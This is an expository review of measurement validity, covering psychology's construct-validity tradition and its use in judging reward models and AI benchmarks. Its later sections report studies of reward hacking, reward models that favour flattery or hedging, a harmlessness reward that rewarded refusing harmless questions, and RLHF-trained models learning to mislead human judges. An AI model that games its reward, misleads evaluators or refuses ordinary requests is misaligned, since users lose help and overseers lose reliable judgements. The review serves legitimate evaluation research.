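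Training an AI model favours high-scoring answers, including any that the reward model overrates, whereas Wedgwood's firing process did not favour the temperatures at which clay gave the most exaggerated readings. Wang and colleagues also expect strong optimization to push a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

### How much accuracy is lost

Measuring the loss requires knowing which of the new answers are good, which is easiest when the questions have an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used such questions to test a judge model whose reward is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on these rewards for 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers per run. The researchers checked the answers against a key that the judge never saw, then compared the judge's probabilities with how often the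 answers were right. The average gap, called calibration error, was 0.074, or about seven percentage points, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same underlying model.

The better judge also showed no sign of drift. Its average reward stayed four to six points below the true accuracy throughout, so the language model had not learned to write answers that the judge overrated on average. This is good evidence that a reward can keep measuring the same thing as answers change. But the training was a fairly weak test of the judge, because in 57 percent of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which gave the language model almost nothing to learn from. A longer run, or a task such as essay writing that has no answer key, might give a different result.

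Good results on a public benchmark are a poor substitute for this kind of check. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with various reward models and measured how much each language model improved, as judged by another reward model that stood in for the truth. Reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, tended to produce less improvement. Their accuracy on examples from the training set was a much better predictor.

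The kind of change in the answers also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which derive the score from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of an answer. Both learned from the same data. The implicit models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the wording changed, but did as well or better when the subject changed. A single figure for accuracy "under distribution shift" can therefore mislead.

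### Inverse reward design

A system could also take into account which situations its designer had in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this for hand-written rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, thinking only of maps with grass and dirt paths. The reward works well on those maps, but then the robot encounters lava, which the reward does not cover. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a value of zero and walks across it whenever that is shorter.

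Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Let w be the true weights on grass, dirt, lava and so on, and w̃ the weights the designer wrote for the familiar environment M. Let φ(w̃) be how much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows w̃ in M. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ(w̃), the sum of each amount times its true weight. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M:

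P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

Here β expresses how reliably the designer chooses well, and Z(w) adds up the top line over every reward the designer might have written. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

M contains no lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). Unless the robot already connected lava with other terrain, reading the reward doesn't change its probabilities for that weight. The robot then plans cautiously. It draws several sets of weights that fit the evidence, finds each route's worst result under them, and takes the route whose worst result is best. In the researchers' grid-world tests, robots that planned this way mostly avoided the lava, while robots that followed the written reward often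 crossed it.

This caution also makes the robot avoid new kinds of terrain that are harmless. One way to reduce this problem is to give the robot evidence from more settings. In 2018, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan had designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards as evidence about one goal. In user studies, this was faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the results were better.

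Researchers have tried similar caution with language models. They train several reward models on the same judgements and use a pessimistic combination of the scores, such as the lowest. They expect the scores to differ on unfamiliar answers. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced over-optimization. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did not eliminate reward hacking, because the reward models often made the same errors, and when they all overrate an answer, even the lowest score is too high.

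## Construct validity and how a test score is checked

Wedgwood's critics could appeal to what everyone who worked with hot metal already knew, but psychologists who measure anxiety or intelligence often have nothing so firm. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what research a publisher should do before releasing a test. The usual advice was to compare the test with something better, but for many tests nothing better existed. Two of the committee's members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained what to do in that case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

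### When no criterion is good enough

Psychologists call the better measure a criterion. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle cares only about whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Comparing the scores with the criterion gives a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and at 0 they show no tendency to do so. Other tests need no criterion because their questions are a sample of what the tester cares about, such as the words pupils should be able to spell.

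Both methods work only if people already accept the job, or the list of words, as defining what the test is for. Cronbach and Meehl give an example with no such accepted standard. Suppose psychologists suspect a trait of "compulsive rigidity" in people who count the dots in a figure during a test. To check, they ask a psychiatrist to rate the same patients. The psychiatrist rates one man as rigid although he did not count the dots, explaining that he was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the psychiatrist generally agree, they probably reflect something in common, but neither can serve as the standard for the other. Any further criterion used to check the psychiatrist would itself need checking.

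### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the set of laws in which it occurs, which they called a nomological network. These laws can connect observable things to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to each other. At least some must involve observations, or nobody could test the network. They offered this as an alternative to operationalism, which defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although no single procedure measures both, because their theory ties the two measurements to one quantity.

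Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. As a way of predicting sweat, the test needs no further interpretation. Questions arise once somebody says that X measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Ambitious students would sweat at bad news too. The two readings lead to different expectations elsewhere, so Cronbach and Meehl add some further results:

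- X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is.
- It correlates 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking.
- It correlates 0.68 with the Taylor Anxiety Scale, an existing questionnaire.
- Average scores are highest among patients with anxiety, lower among those with depression, lower again among people without a diagnosis, and lowest among psychopaths.
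- X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values.

Ambition does not explain why high scorers think badly under electric shock, and if the test measured ambition, scores should have shown some correlation with career aims. None of the correlations is very high, but they come from quite different situations, and it is hard to think of another single trait that would produce them all.

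A construct can extend far beyond the behaviour that first defined it. For example, psychologists developed one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found raised scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors thought them unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a short description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. Clinicians who knew the scale could easily guess such results because they had a rough theory of the personality behind high scores.

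A rough theory can also make it too easy to explain away a failed prediction. The test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly, and the result alone doesn't show which. The test's inventor can conclude "so much the worse for the theory", but Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the inventor then finds a better theory and tests it on fresh data. They also want the network stated openly. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as attacking people and another also counts repressed hostility, the same evidence can count against a test under the first definition and support it under the second.

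### How much of the score is the construct

Cronbach and Meehl wanted psychologists to estimate what share of the variance in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than just conclude that the test "is valid". Variance is a measure of how much the scores differ from person to person. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common.

Take a test of creativity, and suppose that psychologists define creativity as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40² = 0.16, so at least 16 percent of the variance is irrelevant and at most 84 percent can be creativity. Now suppose the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that needs some inventiveness. Since 0.60² = 0.36, about 36 percent is a lower limit. (These are shares of the reliable variance, leaving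 out random error.)

The true share therefore seems to be between 36 and 84 percent, but both limits depend on assumptions. The lower limit may be too high because the puzzle does not measure only creativity. If the puzzle and the test both favour people who stay calm under observation, some of the 36 percent is calmness. The upper limit depends on how creativity is defined, because someone who thinks creativity draws on knowledge would have no reason to subtract the 16 percent. Further studies can narrow the range, but in Cronbach and Meehl's view an exact figure is rarely possible.

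### The thermometer and the coached pupil

People can come to trust a measure more than the criterion that first validated it. People first understood temperature through touch, and touch was the criterion when they found that mercury expanded in things that felt hotter. But observers agreed well on thermometer readings, and the readings also made nature look more orderly because, for example, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained mercury's expansion by the motion of particles too small to see. Today, when touch and a thermometer reading conflict, people believe the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way".

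Cronbach and Meehl think that intelligence tests came to be trusted over teachers' judgements, much as thermometers came to be trusted over touch. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its scores tended to agree with those judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have trusted the test and looked for whatever was misleading the teachers. The comparison is generous to the test, because the thermometer overtook touch by leading to simpler laws and a theory that explained its readings, and they list nothing comparable for the Binet scale. When a measure conflicts with the judgement behind it, the measure may be the better of the two, but showing this requires evidence that depends on neither.

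One way to get such evidence is to change the scores on purpose. Cronbach and Meehl borrow an example from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, in which teachers coach some pupils for an intelligence test and their scores go up. If the pupils' schoolwork also improves, the coaching has raised their intellectual ability and the test has detected the change, which counts in the test's favour. If they do better only on the test, it is a poor measure of intellectual ability. For Texarkana, the equivalent question is whether pupils who had learned the answers to the test could also read an unfamiliar page better. Answering it requires an audit measure, such as a reading test that did not affect the firm's fee.

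Psychologists can run a similar experiment on personality questionnaires by giving people different instructions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". If the scores change a lot, they can tell us only so much about a person's usual behaviour. The experiment shows how far people can distort their answers, but researchers still have to find out how far they do so when applying for a real job.

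### Agreement for the wrong reason

Two measures can agree because they reflect the same trait or because they use the same method. Reward models can likewise agree because they share an error. In 1959, Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell these two causes of agreement apart in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table.

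One of their examples uses data that G. D. Mayo published in 1956 on the intelligence and effort of 166 people, assessed by peer ratings and by objective measurement.

| | Intelligence, rated | Effort, rated | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, rated | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | **0.46** | 0.29 | – | |
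| Effort, objective | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | – |

The bold figures are the correlations between two measures of the same trait by different methods. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistently a method agrees with itself. Campbell and Fiske have four requirements:

- The bold figures should be well above zero, and they are.
- Each should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Here they fail, because rated intelligence correlates 0.46 with objective effort. That equals the bold figure for intelligence and exceeds the one for effort.
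- Each should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The ratings fail again, since rated intelligence and rated effort correlate 0.66. The two objective measures correlate only 0.10, so they pass.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare.

The whole table shows that people whom their peers called intelligent were as likely to be hard workers as to be good at intelligence tests. A researcher who saw only the 0.46 and the 0.40 would have missed this and thought the ratings fairly good. The ratings show what psychologists call a halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one quality spreads to others. Edward Thorndike had noticed it by 1920, when he found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices.

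The table also separates reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Mayo's ratings had reliabilities of about 0.85 but did not distinguish intelligence from effort. *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack, 2021) gives the example of hair length, which can be measured very reliably. A researcher who used it to measure intelligence would repeatedly find that women are more intelligent than men.

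Laboratory measurements of animals have the same weakness. Tolman measured hunger by time since feeding. A 1937 study by E. E. Anderson instead used rats' behaviour in an activity wheel and in an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst measured in the wheel correlated 0.87, about as closely as either measure correlated with itself when repeated. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in the box. The wheel apparently measured something about running in wheels as well as the drives Anderson wanted to measure.

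Test results can meet most of the requirements and still be hard to interpret. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, people answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some with pictures. The two mechanical tests correlated 0.61 and the two electrical tests 0.51, which is higher than the 0.49 and 0.45 between different subjects in different formats. Those last two correlations may be so high because people who had worked in a machine shop knew more about both subjects, or because all four tests used multiple-choice questions, which suit some people better than others. Campbell and Fiske say that choosing between these explanations requires adding methods that differ more.

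Before testing any theory about a construct, they wanted researchers to have at least two quite different ways of measuring it. Bridgman, by contrast, held that two sets of operations strictly meant two concepts. The two measures must agree more with each other than with measures of something else, but they need not agree completely. What counts as trait and what counts as method depends on what is being studied. A habit of agreeing with every statement spoils the results of a psychologist studying attitudes, but another psychologist may want to measure that habit.

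Instead of inspecting the table, researchers later used statistical models to estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026), these models often fail to reach a solution, and experts disagree about how to specify them. It proposes keeping Campbell and Fiske's original guidelines but applying them to correlations that a model has first corrected for measurement error.

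### Too narrow and too broad

The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), divides the faults in test scores into two kinds. A test suffers from construct underrepresentation if it leaves out an important part of the construct, as a driving test held entirely in an empty car park would. A test suffers from construct-irrelevant variance if its scores also reflect something other than the construct. Messick thinks every assessment has both faults to some degree.

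Irrelevant influences can lower or raise a score. A science exam with long, difficult instructions gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of science deserves. A score can be too high if a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test, or if a musician has practised the piece meant to test sight-reading. The coached pupils in Texarkana also had scores that overstated their reading ability.

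What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. The ability to explain mathematics clearly is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had adopted standards that included it in a broader construct, "mathematical power". Correlations alone can't settle this, because the test's users must first decide what they want to measure.

Reducing one fault can make the other worse. Educators often prefer long, realistic tasks to multiple-choice questions, hoping to capture more of what pupils can do. But realistic tasks take time, so pupils complete only a few, which may cover little of the subject. Realistic settings also contain clues that help some pupils for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. A right answer reached without using the skill is not evidence of it, so Messick wants evidence about how people arrive at their answers as well as about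 their scores. Researchers can record people's eye movements, for instance, or ask them to think aloud.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

Psychologists who agree on most of these methods disagree about what validity is. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick went further, arguing that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people base on them. The same reading scores might support the conclusion that a pupil reads badly but not a decision to make the pupil repeat a year.

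Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but only when they result from a flaw in the test. If people lose opportunities because the test left out something they could do, or required something irrelevant, the harm is evidence against the test. If a fair test reveals a real but unwelcome difference between groups, he regards that as a problem for social policy. Shepard (2016) agrees that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses, but thinks Messick was wrong to arrange evidence, consequences, interpretation and use in a four-part table, because it encouraged people to separate matters that belong together.

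Michael Kane turned this view into a two-step procedure, described in *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*. The researcher first writes down every inference that leads from the score to the decision, then examines the evidence for each. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* gives the example of a vocabulary test. If the score is only an estimate of vocabulary, good questions and a reliable total may be enough. Treating it as a sign of general language ability adds another inference, which needs its own evidence. If a school uses the score to decide whom to admit, the standard of evidence should rise again. The approach has spread beyond education, and *The argument-based approach to validity* (2026) reports that it informs recent guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on measuring patients' health.

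Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the whole approach and define validity by two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) complain that theorists have given little attention to what it means for a test to be valid, compared with how to find out whether it is and when to use its scores.

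Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit argue that it is absurd to make validity depend on the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, largely because the theory behind it may be false. They use the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If good evidence were enough, a measure of phlogiston could have been valid while chemists had good reason to believe in it, even though phlogiston never existed. A network of laws does not remove this difficulty. *Primacy of theory* (2024) explains that a follower of Cronbach and Meehl in the logical positivist tradition can call a test valid if its correlations match the relations in the theory. They might match even if the attribute did not exist.

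A defender of Messick or Kane can reply that evidence is all anyone has. Telling an eighteenth-century chemist to check that phlogiston existed would not have helped if the chemist already thought the evidence showed that it did. The condition also seems too strict for some useful measures. A company may find that its satisfaction survey predicts which customers will leave, without taking a view on whether satisfaction is a single thing in customers' heads. Under the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, the survey could predict well and still not be a valid measure of satisfaction. Borsboom and colleagues could accept this and say that prediction and measurement are different achievements, as Cronbach and Meehl also recognised in the sweating palms example.

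The two views reach the same verdict on Texarkana for different reasons. Messick and Kane would say that the evidence did not support interpreting the gains as gains in reading. Borsboom and colleagues would say that knowledge of the test items caused the higher scores. The two views disagree when the test still measures reading but its use does harm. Suppose that every gain in scores reflects a real gain in reading, but schools achieve it by dropping history. Borsboom and colleagues would call the test valid and the policy unwise. Kane would ask whether the evidence justifies using the test in that way, and would consider the loss of history in answering.

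The definition by Borsboom and colleagues is more useful for explaining what is wrong with a bad proxy, because it directs attention to the cause of a high score. They also want validation researchers to study how the attribute produces the responses, and to spend less effort correlating it with other attributes. This overlaps a good deal with Messick's advice to watch people answer the questions. But their definition gives no guidance on whether to use a test, and that decision still requires something like Kane's argument.

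### Thin validation

All of these theories require more work than most researchers do. Borsboom (2006) observed that psychologists rarely use serious measurement models, although specialists had been developing them for a century. Schimmack argues that psychology has a "validation crisis" as well as its better-known problem with replicating results. He cites a 2017 review by Jessica Flake and colleagues, which found that researchers often support a claim of construct validity with reliability alone, a standard that Mayo's ratings would have met.

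The few studies that compare several methods suggest that 30 to 50 percent of the variance in rating scales reflects what the scales are supposed to measure. Schimmack wants researchers to report such figures, so that better measures can replace worse ones, and says that this takes at least three independent methods. The reason is simple algebra. Let a, b and c be the correlations of three measures with the construct, and assume that the measures have nothing else in common. Then the correlation between the first two is

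r₁₂ = a × b,

and the same holds for the other pairs. With only two measures, r₁₂ = 0.40 might mean that 40 percent of the variance in each is valid, or that one is 80 percent valid and the other 20 percent. A third measure removes the ambiguity, because

a² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃.

Schimmack reproduces correlations from a 2015 study in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder listened. The correlations were 0.558 between mothers and fathers, 0.450 between mothers and teachers, and 0.436 between fathers and teachers. The formula gives a² = 0.558 × 0.450 / 0.436, or about 58 percent, for the mothers' ratings. The same calculation gives 54 percent for the fathers' and 35 percent for the teachers'. But mothers and fathers see the child in the same home and talk to each other, so their ratings may not be independent, which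 would inflate the parents' figures.

The algebra estimates how much the raters' judgements have in common, but it doesn't show that the raters agree about listening in particular. They also judged how organised each child was. Different people's ratings of the same quality correlated 0.42 on average, and one person's rating of listening correlated almost as strongly with another's rating of organisation, at 0.40. After allowing for measurement error, the two qualities correlated 0.99. On this evidence, people who fill in the checklist are reporting one general impression of the child, and doctors should not treat the two items as separate symptoms.

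Kane doubts that Schimmack's programme is feasible. He would favour such methods where theory is strong enough, but thinks that "in most areas of research, the required theory is lacking". Schimmack grants that this may be true of educational testing, but replies that workplace psychologists estimated validity with quite basic theories, and found in a 1987 analysis that less than half of the variance was valid. He also suspects that researchers seldom calculate validity partly because the figures are low, and that the inventors of popular tests have too much to gain from claiming success.

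In 2016 the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron made a different complaint about research on well-being. They accept the logic of weighing many kinds of evidence against one another, but they object that in practice researchers who follow it collect correlations between questionnaires and avoid asking what well-being is. It could be pleasure, or satisfaction with one's life, or getting what one values, and a questionnaire that suits one of these accounts may leave out most of another. More precise statistics would not solve this, since every questionnaire in a study might share the same omission. A psychologist could fairly answer that philosophers have not agreed on an account either, but researchers can still state which one a questionnaire assumes, as Cronbach and Meehl required, so that readers who hold another can judge whether the evidence applies to well-being as they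 understand it.

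## Validity tests applied to reward models and AI evaluations

Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some human choices from its training data and counting how often it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Psychologists would call this a test of criterion validity, with the human choices as the criterion. But if developers want helpful answers, and the choices are only evidence of helpfulness, they also have to ask the other questions psychologists ask about tests.

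| For a psychological test | For a reward model |
|---|---|
| Do scores agree with the criterion? | Do the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected? |
| Do scores reflect something irrelevant? | Does an answer gain points just for length, confidence or flattery? |
| Do scores leave out part of the construct? | Does the score ignore qualities that raters could not see? |
| Do scores distinguish one construct from another? | Does a "harmlessness" score reward harmless answers, or just refusals? |
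| Does coaching raise only the score? | Does training on cases like the test improve behaviour elsewhere? |

### Agreement with human choices

A reward model can predict held-out choices well even when many of its training labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to half of the training pairs. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30 percent swapped, the smaller model was still right more than 61 percent of the time. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16 percent swapped labels for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one.

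The formula for fitting reward models explains much of this difference. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time. If someone swaps 30 percent of the labels, the labels favor A in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of cases. A's lead over B shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.49, but A still scores higher, and accuracy measures only which answer scores higher.

Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, and judged the picks with a model trained on the undamaged labels. More damage led to worse picks, and with half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. But the scores the damaged models gave their picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

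In another experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly replaced the chosen answer with the rejected one before the explanation, and people missed 91 percent of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". People's explanations are therefore poor evidence of why they made their original choices, though they might still have had good reasons for them.

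Raters may also disagree about what they are judging. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human choices.) Asking the same question twice can reveal raters who have no settled view, but it cannot reveal this disagreement, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The labels therefore depend heavily on these raters, although the change alone does not show which verdicts were right.

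A reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to the performance of a language model trained with it, partly because performance also depends on how well the two models match. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results can be much worse when the two come from different model families. A more detailed test may predict performance better. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) scores reward models separately on six dimensions of preference and finds that these scores correlate strongly with the performance of the resulting language models.

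### Length, confidence and flattery

Longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model that prefers them may not be rewarding length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two by having a language model rewrite answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each answer without the added feature, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair.

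The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. Lists caused the least conflict because models preferred them in 89.5 percent of pairs and people usually liked them too. When only one answer in a pair from the reward models' training data had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. A comparison with human choices cannot show whether a list makes an answer better or merely more attractive, because developers first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

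Questions with known answers make irrelevant influences easier to identify. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on such questions. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6 percent on average. On questions the models had previously got right, they favoured a wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time when a user suggested it. An answer's position in a multiple-choice list also affected its score.

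Length had opposite effects in different models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues tried to correct such faults inside the models. For hedging, they compared a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on hedged and direct answers. The average difference gave a direction p, and they removed that direction from the activations h before the model calculated a score:

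h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This reduced the effects of hedging, length and position, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1 percent. It did not work for agreement with users, because any change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other harm. Users are often right, so agreement is partly relevant to quality, and removing its effect altogether also removes some of what the score should measure.

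Other attempts to fix one bias have also had side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalising length can make training favour flattery or confidence instead. It cites earlier work in which two methods of reducing the preference for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Writing down the intended construct does not guarantee that a reward model will learn it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. An AI model supplied the preferences used to set the weights, guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages flattery, yet flattery received a positive weight. Because the weights are readable, developers could see the error and forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviour.

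A score can also confuse two constructs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward that favoured refusing to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A separate reward model not used in the training penalised the same refusals. The problem did not appear on a dataset of harmful requests, because refusing was the right response to all of them. Testing only on harmful requests therefore cannot show whether a score measures harmlessness or refusal. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to measure more than one trait for this reason.

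### What raters cannot see

People comparing two sets of instructions can see how clear they look, but not how well they will work. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured both which plans people preferred and how well those plans worked. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants picked the plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random to use in answering the question. The researchers rated each plan by how accurately and quickly people answered, after adjusting for differences in skill.

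The majority preferred the more helpful plan in 52 percent of the mathematics questions and 56 percent of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50 percent. Six reward models did little better, at 51 to 60 percent. Individuals were also about as successful with the plans they had rejected as with those they had preferred, so differences in personal taste do not explain the result.

One trivia question required finding the country where a team's sport originated. People preferred the plan that did this in a single search, but that search led one person to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded. Each plan was attempted only about seven times on average, so the helpfulness ratings must contain some error, which would push all of these percentages towards 50. Even so, the results are good evidence that first impressions miss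 an important part of helpfulness.

Citations can also be misleading. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. In a sample of these conversations, they checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with votes (coefficient 0.273) almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285). These associations do not prove that the citations caused the votes, but they suggest that many users did not check the sources.

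Researchers judging answers about scientific literature were more careful. *SciArena* (2025) found that they preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that more citations made an answer slightly less likely to win, after allowing for its length and content. These judges had access to the cited sources, but they were also experts judging answers to a different kind of question, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The contrast still suggests that missing content results partly from how developers collect choices, and that they can reduce it.

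Training can make the problem worse by producing answers that are harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people's error rate in judging whether a model's answers were correct rose from 42.9 percent before RLHF to 58.5 percent afterwards. For computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

### From fairness metrics to AI benchmarks

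Research on fairness did much to bring the vocabulary of validity into machine learning. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that computer systems often rely on constructs such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They traced many of the harms discussed in fairness research to mismatches between these constructs and the data used to measure them. Arrest records, for example, reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Jacobs and Wallach also thought that researchers' disagreement over the correct mathematical formula for fairness was really a disagreement about what fairness means.

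The same analysis applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that people who design evaluation metrics and people who design reward models face the same choices and the same drawbacks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers handle those choices. Their 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

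- 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, often for concepts such as harmlessness.
- 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured it.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review's own measurements contain error. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, but more consistent reviewers would be unlikely to raise the 16 percent figure above half.

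A benchmark with a weak link to its construct can still support narrower claims. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because that ability can be measured directly and involves similar skills. The claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs much more support, because expert reasoning is a construct and includes abilities that the problems barely test. Like Kane, Salaudeen and colleagues ask evaluators to state the claim first and then judge whether the evidence is enough. This matters outside research because the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one way to decide which models pose systemic risk.

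Tests of AI agents have more places to go wrong. Software often generates the tasks, another AI model plays the user, and an automated judge decides whether the agent succeeded. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a simple way to combine the losses:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃,

where the three factors are the shares of valid signal that survive task generation, simulation and judging. If these stages lose 30, 20 and 25 percent, the result is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, or 42 percent.

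Caban presents the formula as a heuristic rather than a theorem. Multiplying the factors assumes the losses are independent. If all three stages lost the same part of the signal, 70 percent would survive. Caban thinks the formula is more likely to overestimate the surviving signal when one company supplies all the models, because they may share biases that the estimates for each stage miss.

The evidence that individual stages fail is better. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. The flawed tasks included a set of airline bookings, and an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of them. In another study, changing the AI model that played the user changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Little is known about the judging stage. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. The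 correction matters because two judges who each pass 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time.

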